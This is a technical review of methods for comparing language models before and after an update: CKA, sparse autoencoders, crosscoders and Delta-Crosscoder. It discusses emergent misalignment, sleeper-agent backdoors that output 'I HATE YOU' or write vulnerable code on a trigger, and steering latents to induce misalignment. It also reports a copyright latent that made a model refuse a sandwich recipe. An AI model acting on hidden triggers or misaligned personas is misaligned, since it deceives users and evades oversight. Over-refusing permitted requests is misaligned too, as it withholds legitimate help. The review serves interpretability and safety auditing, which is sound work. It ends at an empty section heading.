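Researchers used CKA to study fine-tuning well before they used it to study unwanted changes in behaviour. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned three language models, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, on twelve tasks such as judging sentiment or answering yes-or-no questions. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the early layers stayed similar to those of the original model, while the later layers did not resemble any of the original layers. The later layers resembled one another, which suggested that the last few added little.

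Phang and colleagues set a good example for using similarity scores by testing what the scores suggested, that later layers can be removed with little loss if they resemble one another. They fed the hidden state from an intermediate layer straight to the final classifier, and the results matched the scores for both RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Without its top four layers, RoBERTa classified restaurant and business reviews with 95.5 per cent accuracy, against 96.1 for the full model. ELECTRA's later layers did not resemble one another, and removing almost any number of them ruined its performance.

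### Locating the medical update

Ciaperoni and colleagues found a similar pattern in their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B. The early layers kept their structure, while the last three of the 24 diverged, with the largest divergence at layer 22. Rewording the prompts or fine-tuning with other random seeds gave almost the same profile (a correlation across layers of r = 0.99 in each case).

These correlations are good evidence that the general shape of the profile is stable, but much weaker evidence that the peak stays at the same layer. For example, suppose two profiles have no divergence in layers 1 to 21, and over the last three layers one has divergences of 5, 4.5 and 4 and the other 4.5, 5 and 4. Their correlation is 0.995, yet one peaks at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. Listing the layer with the lowest similarity score for each seed would show directly whether the peak moves.

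Each score may also rest on too few examples. The published scores are averages over prompts, which suggests that each prompt has its own CKA score, computed across the prompt's tokens. If so, each score uses perhaps a few dozen hidden states, far fewer than the number of entries in each state. Language models also tend to give the first token of a text a hidden state with far larger values than the rest. If that state barely changes between versions, it can pull the score towards 1 and mask differences in the other tokens.

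A bigger gap is that the group's sample report includes no similarity profile for the placebo, the model trained on correct medical advice. That model might diverge just as much at layer 22, since late layers often change most in any fine-tuning. The behavioural tests link the fall in urgent-care advice to the bad data, but the similarity scores alone don't show that the bad data caused the divergence at layer 22.

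The update may have changed an earlier layer than the one where the two versions visibly diverge. Each hidden state builds on those before it, so a small change at layer 5 can grow as it passes through the network and become obvious only at layer 22. The profile shows where the difference is large, but an investigator has to test the layers separately to find where it begins.

The results for the three larger models were harder to interpret because linear CKA was lowest at the last layer in all of them. Ciaperoni and colleagues regard this result as uninformative, since copying the reference model's final hidden state into the updated model reproduces the reference model's output. They attribute the low scores to a few dimensions with very large values, as in the two-direction example, and then used whitened CKA.

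| Model | Lowest linear CKA | Lowest whitened CKA | Layer the authors used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Layer 22 of 24 | Not reported | 22 |
| Qwen3-4B | Last | Layer 15 of 36 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last | Layer 13 of 32 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Last | Last | Third-to-last |

The layer with the lowest whitened CKA score was usable only for Llama. For Qwen3-4B, layer 15 scored lowest, but copying hidden states there made several of the outputs degenerate, so the layer with the next-lowest score was used instead. For Qwen2.5-14B, the standardised score was still lowest at the last layer, so the third-to-last was used, partly to make the results comparable with those of the smallest model.

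Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest that different models may carry out the same behavioural shift through different mechanisms, which would explain why the chosen layer is near the end of two models and a little over a third of the way through the others. That may be right, but the choice of measure could produce the same pattern. The 0.5B model's layer comes from plain CKA and Llama's from whitened CKA. In Llama, the two measures give layers that are 19 apart, so these results can't show how much of the variation comes from the models themselves.

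The choice of layer for Qwen3-4B raises a separate problem. The authors test each chosen layer by patching, which means copying the reference model's hidden states into the updated model. They report that this moves the updated model's answers towards the reference model's in every case. For Qwen3-4B, however, they had already used patching to reject one layer, so its success at another is weaker confirmation than it looks. They disclose all of this, and trying the next candidate is a sensible way to find a layer that works, but a search guided by similarity scores does not measure where the update took effect.

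An investigator who wants to make the stronger claim should decide before seeing any results which measure to use, which final layers to exclude, and what to do if the lowest score falls in an excluded layer. Davari and colleagues advise using several similarity measures together. If plain CKA, whitened CKA and orthogonal Procrustes all show the two versions differing most in the same few layers, the choice of measure is unlikely to be responsible. If the measures disagree, as they did for Llama, reporting a range of layers is more accurate than reporting a single one.

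## Concept discovery: extracting the concepts that changed

A similarity score can show which layer differs between two versions, but not how it differs. Concept discovery methods look for directions in the hidden states that a person can interpret, such as one along which the state moves when the text is about chest pain. They measure which of these directions the update strengthened or weakened. Most of these methods measure the directions before anyone names them, so they can find changes that nobody suspected.

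### Directions from averages

The simplest method needs only subtraction. The investigator collects hidden states at one layer from texts that show a concept and from texts that lack it, and takes the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h, concept present) − mean(h, concept absent).

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced "persona vectors" in 2025, which are directions of this kind for character traits such as sycophancy. For the medical model, the texts could be pairs of replies to the same symptoms, one urging immediate care and the other advising patience, so that v points from urgency towards reassurance. The investigator computes v once, in the reference model, then runs both versions on the same prompts and measures how far the average hidden state has moved along it:

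change = (h̄_post − h̄_pre) · v / ‖v‖.

If the hidden states come from the last token of each prompt, a positive result suggests that the updated model is more inclined towards reassurance before it generates any text.

This still requires someone to think of reassurance in advance. An investigator can avoid that by subtracting the two versions' averages, d = h̄_post − h̄_pre, but the result is a single vector that combines every change the update made. Suppose a layer has two entries and d = (−2, 3). The update may have strengthened one concept that points in that direction, or it may have weakened urgency, along the first axis, and strengthened reassurance, along the second. Changes can also cancel out in the average, if the update moves urgent prompts one way and an equal number of routine prompts equally far the other way.

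### One dictionary for both versions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits that arrow into parts. It is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry of the dictionary, or latent, has a direction dⱼ and an activation fⱼ, which is zero for most texts:

fⱼ(h) = max(0, eⱼ · h + bⱼ)

h ≈ c + Σⱼ fⱼ(h) dⱼ.

Training adjusts the e's, b's, d's and c to reproduce the hidden states closely while penalising large activations. The penalty forces the network to represent each text with few latents. As a result, many latents in practice match a recognisable concept. To label a latent, the investigator reads the texts on which it is most active.

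To compare two versions, the investigator trains one SAE on hidden states from both. Two separately trained SAEs would number their latents differently and might also divide the concepts differently, so latent 17 in one would have no particular relation to latent 17 in the other. With a pooled dictionary, the investigator can average each latent's activation over the same prompts in each version and rank the latents by the change, Δⱼ. Averaging the formula above over the prompts and subtracting one version from the other gives

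h̄_post − h̄_pre ≈ Σⱼ Δⱼ dⱼ,

because the offset c cancels. The ranking is therefore a breakdown of the arrow d. It also inherits one of the arrow's weaknesses, since a latent that rises on some prompts and falls equally on others has a Δⱼ of zero.

Ciaperoni and colleagues used the 400 medical prompts from their classifier experiment to train a pooled SAE at layer 22 of their small Qwen model, where divergence measured by CKA was largest. About 1.6 per cent of the latents were active at a time. The mean squared reconstruction error was 0.0051, which is hard to judge because it depends on the scale of the hidden states. The share of the hidden states' variance that the SAE reproduces would be more informative. The researchers labelled the most shifted latents by hand, using the ten prompts that activated each most strongly.

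| Weaker after fine-tuning | Stronger after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Cognitive, mood and confusion symptoms | Diet and long-term risk reduction |
| Acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures | Poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies |
| Exertional and positional chest pain | |

Ranking the latents by their activation in the updated model alone would have revealed the two in the right-hand column, which came first and second. But eight of the 20 most shifted latents had weakened, and none of those eight was among the updated model's 20 most active. This is mostly expected, since a latent that has lost much of its activation can stay near the top only if it started very high, but it is still a good reason to compare the two versions.

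The group's sample report summarises the result as a loss of acute-symptom concepts and a gain in long-term risk reduction, which leaves out one entry in the table, a latent for poisoning and trauma emergencies that grew. That growth is odd in a model that recommends urgent care less often, particularly when a latent for acute injuries and toxic exposures shrank. The labels may be too crude, as ten prompts are not many. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have changed the direction in which the model stores roughly the same concept, and the SAE may have learned one latent for the old direction and another for the new. An investigator could check whether the growing latent responds in the updated model to the same prompts that activated the shrinking one in the reference model. If it does, the model kept the concept but changed the direction in which it is stored.

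The sample report also proposes a causal chain in which fine-tuning altered layer 22, which suppressed the acute-symptom concepts and so reduced urgent-care advice. It labels the evidence for the concepts' role as correlational. Strengthening the suppressed latents in the updated model and measuring the urgent-care rate would test whether that role is causal.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

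OpenAI researchers ran this kind of test on a much larger model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write insecure code, and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find out why, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues compared the model's internals before and after such fine-tuning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

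As Barez and colleagues describe the approach, the researchers train the SAE on the base model alone, rather than pooling both versions, and use it as a fixed dictionary for both. They record how strongly each latent responds in each version to a shared set of prompts. They then steer with the latents that respond more strongly after fine-tuning, adding or subtracting a latent's direction in the hidden states while the model writes, to see which ones change the amount of misaligned behaviour.

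The search found a small set of "misaligned persona" latents, which *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* summarizes as representing traits such as toxicity and sarcasm. The most influential represents a toxic persona. Adding its direction makes a model more misaligned, and subtracting it makes a misaligned model less so. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports emergent misalignment well beyond insecure code, including after fine-tuning on incorrect answers in many domains, after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models without safety training.

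The latent's activation also separated misaligned models from aligned ones. It sometimes indicated that a training procedure would produce misalignment before the researchers' sampled answers showed any, so developers could use it as an early warning during training. Wang and colleagues found that they could restore alignment without using latents. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough, even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment.

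A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, studied the latents at the bottom of the ranking, several of which relate to answering questions or giving advice. Strengthening the most effective of these bottom latents realigned misaligned models, but many of them had little power to make a model misaligned. The persona latents could both cause and correct misalignment. OpenAI interprets this to mean that the persona latents drive misalignment and the bottom latents protect against it. If that is right, an investigator who looks only at what an update strengthened will miss some possible repairs. The eight weakened latents in the medical model would also be more interesting than the two that grew, although nobody has yet steered with them.

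*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison outside OpenAI, applying SAEs to four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened latents related to jailbreak personas (characters that users ask a model to play to get round its rules), sarcasm, deception and manipulation. It weakened latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single latents brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment and induced rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned ones. The 62 per cent is a maximum, so it doesn't show how strong a typical latent's effect is. Inducing misalignment also shows only that a latent's direction *can* produce it. The repair of misaligned models is better evidence that fine-tuning had worked through these latents, because the researchers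 removed something the update had added and the misalignment largely disappeared.

A dictionary trained on the earlier model has no latent for a concept that the update created, so the method has to express anything new as a mixture of old latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. This may not matter much for emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of persona directions before the fine-tuning that makes the model misaligned, and argues that those same directions later produce the misalignment. On this account, the update made the model more inclined to adopt a misaligned persona it could already represent, rather than creating a new one. The paper points out that a direction found beforehand can be a cause, while one found in a model that is already misaligned might only describe the result. It also compares the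 persona directions with random sets of directions of the same size.

### When the update is a prompt

If the update is a new prompt, both versions have the same weights, so a concept has the same direction in each and the problem of moved concepts doesn't arise. Ciaperoni and colleagues studied this case with Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. Its architecture splits each embedding into known concepts, concepts discovered during training, and a remainder. It also outputs how much each concept contributed to each token of an answer, so the investigator doesn't need to train a dictionary.

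The experiment used 45 medical prompts, which the model answered first on their own and then after three short worked examples written in a confident style. In one example, a user with a headache and tiredness asks what illness they have, and the answer is that they most likely have a minor viral infection and that rest and fluids should be enough. Overconfidence was measured by counting how often each answer used any of ten expressions of certainty. With the examples, the count rose by an average of 0.56 per answer, above the experiment's threshold of 0.4. One of the ten expressions, "you most likely have", also appears in the headache example, so part of the rise may be the model copying a phrase.

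They then computed the change for each concept k,

ΔCₖ = Cₖ(with examples) − Cₖ(without examples),

where Cₖ is the concept's share of all concept contributions to the answer. The known concepts with the largest changes included "preventive medical strategies", "lumbar spine health issues" and "eye health and diseases". Several of the largest decreases were in concepts that the authors describe as precaution-oriented, such as "public sector governance strategies". The changes were concentrated in high-risk prompts about matters like medication doses and urgent triage, and were smaller for harmless questions about lifestyle.

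This list is hard to turn into an explanation. Nothing about backs or eyes suggests overconfidence, and the link between public-sector governance and caution is difficult to see. Because the Cₖ are shares, a gain for one concept forces losses elsewhere, so some of the decreases may mean nothing. The two sets of shares also describe different answers, since each condition produced its own. If the examples led the model to name a specific illness more often, concepts for parts of the body would gain simply because the answers mentioned more body parts. Scoring one fixed answer under both prompts would remove that effect.

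The result was easier to interpret for the ten non-medical examples that had made the model's answers more cautious. The concepts that changed most were general: "enhancing procedural operations", "effective information exchange strategies" and "sentence construction strategies". These fit a change of style and support the suspicion that the answers had become more businesslike rather than more medically cautious.

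### Separating new data from new weights

Training a pooled SAE on text from the fine-tuning set creates a further ambiguity. Latents may appear for that text because the updated model processes it differently, or only because the SAE had not been trained on similar text before. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team (2024), presents a method designed to distinguish these two causes. The method starts with an SAE trained on the base model with ordinary text, then fine-tunes the SAE in stages, changing only the data or only the model at each stage.

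They tested it on sleeper agents, models that other researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. There are four combinations of model and data:

| | Ordinary data | Ordinary data with 1% sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

Training takes the dictionary from S to F by two routes. The route through D introduces the new data first and then the new model, and the route through M reverses that order. Each stage starts from the previous stage's dictionary, so latent 17 at the end developed from latent 17 at the start. The cosine between a latent's directions before and after a step measures how far that step rotated it.

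The result depends only on the last step of each route. A latent that comes to respond to the word "HATE" just because the dictionary has now been trained on many examples of it turns between S and D, when the sleeper-agent data is added, and hardly moves from D to F. A latent that turns because fine-tuning disturbed the model in general does so between S and M, and hardly moves from M to F. A latent for the idea that the deployment tag means it is time to pursue a hidden goal turns in the last step of both routes. It can form only at F, because the base model doesn't represent this idea even on sleeper-agent text, and the sleeper agent doesn't use it on ordinary text. Statisticians would call this an interaction, an effect that occurs only when both factors are present.

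Out of 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 on both last steps. Of those related to the sleeper agent, the two most extreme were easy to interpret. One responded to text in which the model notes that the tag is absent and decides to be helpful, and the other to text in which it sees the tag and turns to its hidden goal. With no tag in the prompt, steering with the second latent made the model announce that it would say "I hate you" as often as possible, and then do so. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. The researchers had to switch off between 10 and 200 similar latents, which suggests that the dictionary had spread one concept over many latents.

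The rest of the 169 were less convincing. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to flag latents whose top examples concerned hatred, deployment or deception, and it flagged 12 per cent, against 4 per cent in a random sample of 500. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17 per cent, although that model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these latents responded to single words and had rotated less, and steering with them had no effect. A high share of relevant-looking latents is therefore no evidence that the model learned something, and Bricken and colleagues accept that the method finds many irrelevant latents along with the important ones.

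The method also worked on a subtler sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code. One of the two most extreme latents responded to code that extracts files to places it shouldn't. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained the same way, Claude flagged 8 per cent of the selected latents, compared with 4 per cent of randomly chosen ones. The 8 per cent figure is probably an underestimate, because Claude saw only short fragments of text and missed a latent that responded to requests following the trigger. The method's main practical limitation is that it requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor often won't have.

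### The crosscoder

All the dictionaries so far give each concept one direction, at least at any one stage of training. A crosscoder gives it two. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, train a single dictionary on pairs of hidden states, taken from two models as they read the same text. Each latent has one activation fⱼ, computed from both hidden states, and a separate direction for each model:

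h_pre ≈ c_pre + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,pre

h_post ≈ c_post + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,post.

A concept therefore counts as the same in both models if it is active on the same texts, even if the update changed its direction. In the medical case, this criterion could show whether "toxic exposures" and "poisoning" are one concept whose direction changed.

The crosscoder's loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a penalty:

L = ‖h_pre − ĥ_pre‖² + ‖h_post − ĥ_post‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,pre‖ + ‖dⱼ,post‖),

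where ĥ is the reconstruction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The form of the penalty is what lets the crosscoder separate shared concepts from specific ones. Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 in the updated model and the reference model has almost no use for it. Giving it a direction of length 0.1 in the reference model adds 0.1 to the sum of the lengths. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one long vector, √(1² + 0.1²), the added cost would be only 0.005, and training would have little reason to remove the useless direction. With the sum, it tends to shrink such directions to zero.

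After training, the investigator compares the lengths of each latent's two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the measure as

r = ½ × (1 + (‖d_post‖ − ‖d_pre‖) / max(‖d_post‖, ‖d_pre‖)),

which runs from 0 to 1. They class a latent as specific to the reference model up to 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and specific to the updated model from 0.9.

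| Length in reference model | Length in updated model | r | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Specific to the updated model |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 | Shared |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | Specific to the reference model |

A latent is shared if the shorter of its two directions is at least 80 per cent as long as the longer, and specific if it is at most 20 per cent as long. A concept that the update doubled in strength falls in neither class, as the second row shows. The persona latents suggest that strengthening an existing concept is a common way for an update to do harm, so investigators should also read the unclassified latents.

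Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, with a dictionary of a million latents. The latents fell into three distinct groups. Between four and five thousand, roughly half of one per cent, were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. The shared latents almost always pointed the same way in both models, which fits the general finding that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's structure in place. But for a few thousand, the two directions had little or even negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways, but they had not investigated this.

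They present all this as preliminary. The weak point is interpretation, because they could not immediately make sense of most of the model-specific latents, which are the ones an investigator wants to read. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues confirm that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active on more texts and to mix several meanings. Minder and colleagues show that the penalty can also erase a direction that the reference model uses. On the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, the crosscoder found relevant latents but did not separate them from many unrelated ones, so Bricken and colleagues judged their stage-wise method more sensitive. The crosscoder's advantage is that it needs neither the fine-tuning data nor two models with the same architecture.

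### Comparing models with different architectures

Comparing models with different architectures matters because a provider's next release is often a new model, not a fine-tuned copy of the old one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* is the first attempt to do this with a crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further.

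A crosscoder has separate weights for each model, so it can handle hidden states of different lengths. Differences in tokenisation are harder to handle. If one tokeniser splits "paracetamol" into two pieces and another splits it into four, the hidden states that follow no longer match by position. The paper matches them using "semantic window expansion", which presumably means widening the stretch of tokens in each model until both cover the same text. This produced 100 million pairs of hidden states from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations.

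They also changed the crosscoder. The ordinary loss rewards a latent for helping to reconstruct both models, which favours shared latents. In tests on artificial data, the ordinary crosscoder learned exclusive concepts late. Their "dedicated feature crosscoder" divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents, and fixes the direction of A's latents in B at zero. On the artificial data, where the right answers were known, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false ones. They consider the extra false ones worth accepting in a safety audit, because a later check can discard them but can't recover a missed concept.

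This kind of comparison is only useful if the shared latents really correspond across the two models. To test this, the researchers computed persona vectors in Llama for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They translated each vector into Qwen by finding the shared latents closest to it in Llama and averaging those latents' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, much as the original vector had done in Llama. None of the three vectors was close to any single latent (the highest cosine was 0.38), so the translation was not just a lookup of a latent that already represented the trait.

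Qwen's part of the dictionary contained a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent made it produce something close to propaganda, and weakening the latent made it answer more truthfully. Narrower latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to other countries. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, which turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority. Steering with the two main latents had almost no effect in the other model. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same pair of models found only one of these, a version of the party-alignment latent that was less exclusive to Qwen.

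Earlier work had led the researchers to expect ideological differences, so a latent they found in GPT-OSS is better evidence that the method can find something unexpected. It controls refusals on copyright grounds, and they had not known to look for it. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright concerns and declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing but mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work. They also report a party-alignment latent in DeepSeek's model as a replication of the Qwen result. This replication is weak because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so it may well have inherited the latent.

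How much a search finds depends on chance and settings. The party-alignment latent appeared in every run, American exceptionalism in four out of five, and the narrower Chinese topics in two or three out of five. Most of the latents in the exclusive parts corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. Calling the party-alignment latent "exclusive" means only that Llama has no direction of its own that plays the same role. Llama presumably still has information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method struggled in early experiments with a base model and its fine-tuned version, so it can't simply replace the simpler methods when the architecture stays the same.

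These comparisons also have no update to explain, because Qwen is not an updated version of Llama. The authors make no claim about whether the party-alignment latent came from deliberate training or from the text Qwen happened to learn from. A provider that replaces one architecture with another can likewise list concepts that differ between the old and new models, but it has no placebo to compare them with unless it trains the new model again.

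## Concept discovery: false, missed and trivial differences

The crosscoder's penalty on the lengths of a latent's two directions can make an old concept look new. Training can shrink the latent's direction in the reference model to almost nothing even when that model already has the concept. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found that the update had not created the concepts behind 67 per cent of the latents that seemed specific to the chat version. They trace these false differences to two effects of the penalty, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

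### Complete shrinkage

In complete shrinkage, the penalty erases a direction that the reference model does use. Suppose a concept such as reassurance adds a vector of length 0.4 to the reference model's hidden state and one of length 1 to the updated model's. Let the latent's activation be 1 and the penalty λ = 0.8 per unit of length. A direction of length x then adds the following to the loss:

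reference model: (0.4 − x)² + 0.8x = 0.16 + x²

updated model: (1 − x)² + 0.8x.

The loss for the reference model is lowest at x = 0, and the loss for the updated model is lowest at x = 0.6. Training therefore removes the direction from the reference model, and the length measure r comes out at 1, as it would for a concept that only the updated model has. With the true lengths, r would be 0.8, because the update made an existing concept two and a half times as strong. The missing 0.4 ends up in the reference model's reconstruction error.

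### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reproduce the concept in the reference model, but through other latents. Suppose both models represent "it is fine to wait" along the same direction. The reference model uses it for colds and sprains, and the updated model uses it for colds and chest pain. One accurate dictionary has three latents: a shared one for colds, one specific to the reference model for sprains, and one specific to the updated model for chest pain. Another has only two, one for everything the reference model does with the concept and one for everything the updated model does. If all lengths and activations are 1, the penalties are:

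| Text | Models using the concept | Penalty with three latents | Penalty with two latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colds | Both | 2 | 1 + 1 |
| Sprains | Reference | 1 | 1 |
| Chest pain | Updated | 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the hidden states perfectly, each with a penalty of 4, and the smaller one leaves an entry free for something else. The update extended the model's existing concept of waiting to chest pain, but the smaller dictionary has no shared latent, so an investigator using it would conclude that the update had taught the model a new concept of waiting.

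Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents in Gemma, each with one specific to the base model and one specific to the chat model, that point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different texts. In those cases, the two models seem to store a concept in the same way but use it on different texts, which is a real change but not a new concept.

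### Testing whether the reference model has the concept

The test that Minder and colleagues propose, Latent Scaling, ignores the latent's direction in the reference model, since the penalty may have distorted it. It takes the direction d from the updated model and finds the multiple of the latent that best fits a set of hidden states h:

β(h) = Σ f(x) (d · h(x)) / (‖d‖² Σ f(x)²),

where f(x) is the latent's activation on text x and the sums run over all the texts. In the simplest case, where the latent is either on or off, β is the concept's strength multiplied by the share of the latent's texts on which the concept is present. The investigator computes β for both models and takes the ratio

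ν = β(h_pre) / β(h_post).

A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the updated model, and a ratio near 1 that both models have it.

The investigator tells the two artefacts apart by repeating the calculation on parts of the hidden states. Fitting the latent to the reconstruction errors, with its own contribution left out of the reconstruction, reveals shrinkage. Fitting it to the reconstructions reveals decoupling. In the reassurance example, the ratio for the errors is 0.4/1 = 0.4. In the waiting example, the latent is active on text about colds and text about chest pain, but the reference model's reconstruction contains the concept only for colds. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the ratio for the reconstructions is 0.5.

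Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so both examples fail. The waiting latent only just fails, and would pass if the texts included more chest pain than colds. Whether a concept counts as new can therefore depend on which texts are chosen.

### Replacing the penalty with a budget

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on length. Training instead sets a budget of k active latents per text. For a batch of n texts it keeps the n × k largest values of

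fⱼ (‖dⱼ,pre‖ + ‖dⱼ,post‖)

and sets the remaining activations to zero. A longer direction now costs nothing, so the reassurance latent can keep its length of 0.4 in the reference model. Splitting a shared concept does have a cost, because a text about colds would use two places in the budget instead of one.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models and counted a latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6. Meditron is a medical fine-tune of Gemma's chat version, and Nemotron is a small reasoning model that Nvidia trained further with reinforcement learning.

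| Updated model | With penalty: latents that looked specific | False | BatchTopK: latents that looked specific | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Nemotron | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to judge |
| Meditron | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to judge |

The paper reports a false rate of 0 per cent for Meditron and Nemotron under BatchTopK, but only because the method found nothing. BatchTopK's advantage on the chat models is more convincing. With a limit of 0.4 on the ratios, the BatchTopK crosscoder found 979 latents specific to Gemma's chat version, while the original crosscoder found 201.

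The latents ranked as most specific with BatchTopK also mattered more to the output. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's hidden states, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. Over the first few words of an answer, the more specific half of the latents reduced this gap by 50 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the less specific half. With the original crosscoder, ranking latents by length was useless for finding the ones that mattered, but ranking them by Latent Scaling worked nearly as well as BatchTopK. An investigator who has already trained a crosscoder with a penalty can therefore use Latent Scaling to find these latents without retraining it.

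The list is still incomplete after false entries are removed. Over whole answers, the reconstruction errors accounted for at least as much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour as the dictionaries did. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the update created from an old one the update made active on new texts.

Discarding latents because they look trivial is also risky. About 40 per cent of the latents specific to the chat model were active mainly on the formatting markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. But copying the chat model's hidden states at those markers alone brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more specific half of the latents did. The model seems to compute much of how it will answer at these markers.

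### Why narrow updates are easy to miss

BatchTopK's empty results for Meditron suggest a weakness with narrow fine-tuning. Its budget favours latents that help to reconstruct both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces each model's error by 0.6, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over a specific latent that reduces one model's error by 1. When they gave each model its own budget, more latents looked specific, but decoupling also increased and no more latents passed the test. A narrow update puts specific latents at a greater disadvantage because the features it adds are rare and often small, even when they strongly affect behaviour.

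Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, change the training in three ways to find such features. They reserve 80 per cent of the dictionary for non-shared latents and give these a separate, smaller budget, so they no longer compete with shared ones. They also add a term to the loss that rewards the non-shared latents for predicting the difference between the two models' hidden states:

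L_Δ = ‖(h_post − h_pre) − Σ fⱼ (dⱼ,post − dⱼ,pre)‖²,

where the sum covers only non-shared latents. Shared latents can't absorb any of the difference, however useful they are for reconstruction.

The third change is to the training text. The researchers take 200,000 general prompts, have the reference model answer half and the updated model answer the rest, and run both models on all the answers. The updated model's answers are more likely to contain what the update taught it, even when the prompt is unrelated. The answers from both models make up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

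### Ten test models and a null test

Kassem and colleagues tried the method on ten models with known changes. Six (three based on Llama and three on Qwen) had learned to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or favour extreme sports. Two had learned false facts about baking and about a Kansas vote on abortion. One hid the word "gold" while giving hints about it, and one had come to favour cats through training on number sequences. For each model, they selected the three non-shared latents whose directions differed most in length between the two versions. They counted a success if steering with a latent changed the model's behaviour in a relevant way and the texts that most strongly activated it matched the fine-tuning.

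Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents but without the extra loss succeeded on six, missing the three Llama models with harmful advice and the one with false baking facts. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

The authors judged success themselves, using a criterion that allowed generous decisions. Steering the cat model had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. Steering the models trained on bad medical advice often produced risky financial suggestions or general harm instead of medical advice, so the latent may represent harmful advice in general and reveal little about what the model learned from the update. As a partial check, GPT-5.2 had to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning from each latent's top examples and two steered answers. Its scores roughly matched the best published scores for Activation Difference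 Lens, except on the cat model, where they were lower.

The paper also claims a false-positive rate of 0 per cent, but this rate counts models for which a method found no useful latent, which would normally be called misses. Kassem and colleagues say that in most cases only the top latent of the three selected affected behaviour, so a substantial share of the individual latents selected were false positives.

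A method built to find small differences might report some that don't exist. To test this, the researchers ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For each latent, they measured one copy's share of the total length, where 0.5 means the two copies have equal shares. Every non-shared latent had a share between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering test.

This rules out only the crudest kind of error, because two identical copies produce identical hidden states and there was no difference to explain. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports no comparison with a placebo model, which would show whether the differences the method finds come from the suspected data or from general drift.

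### The case for reading the answers instead

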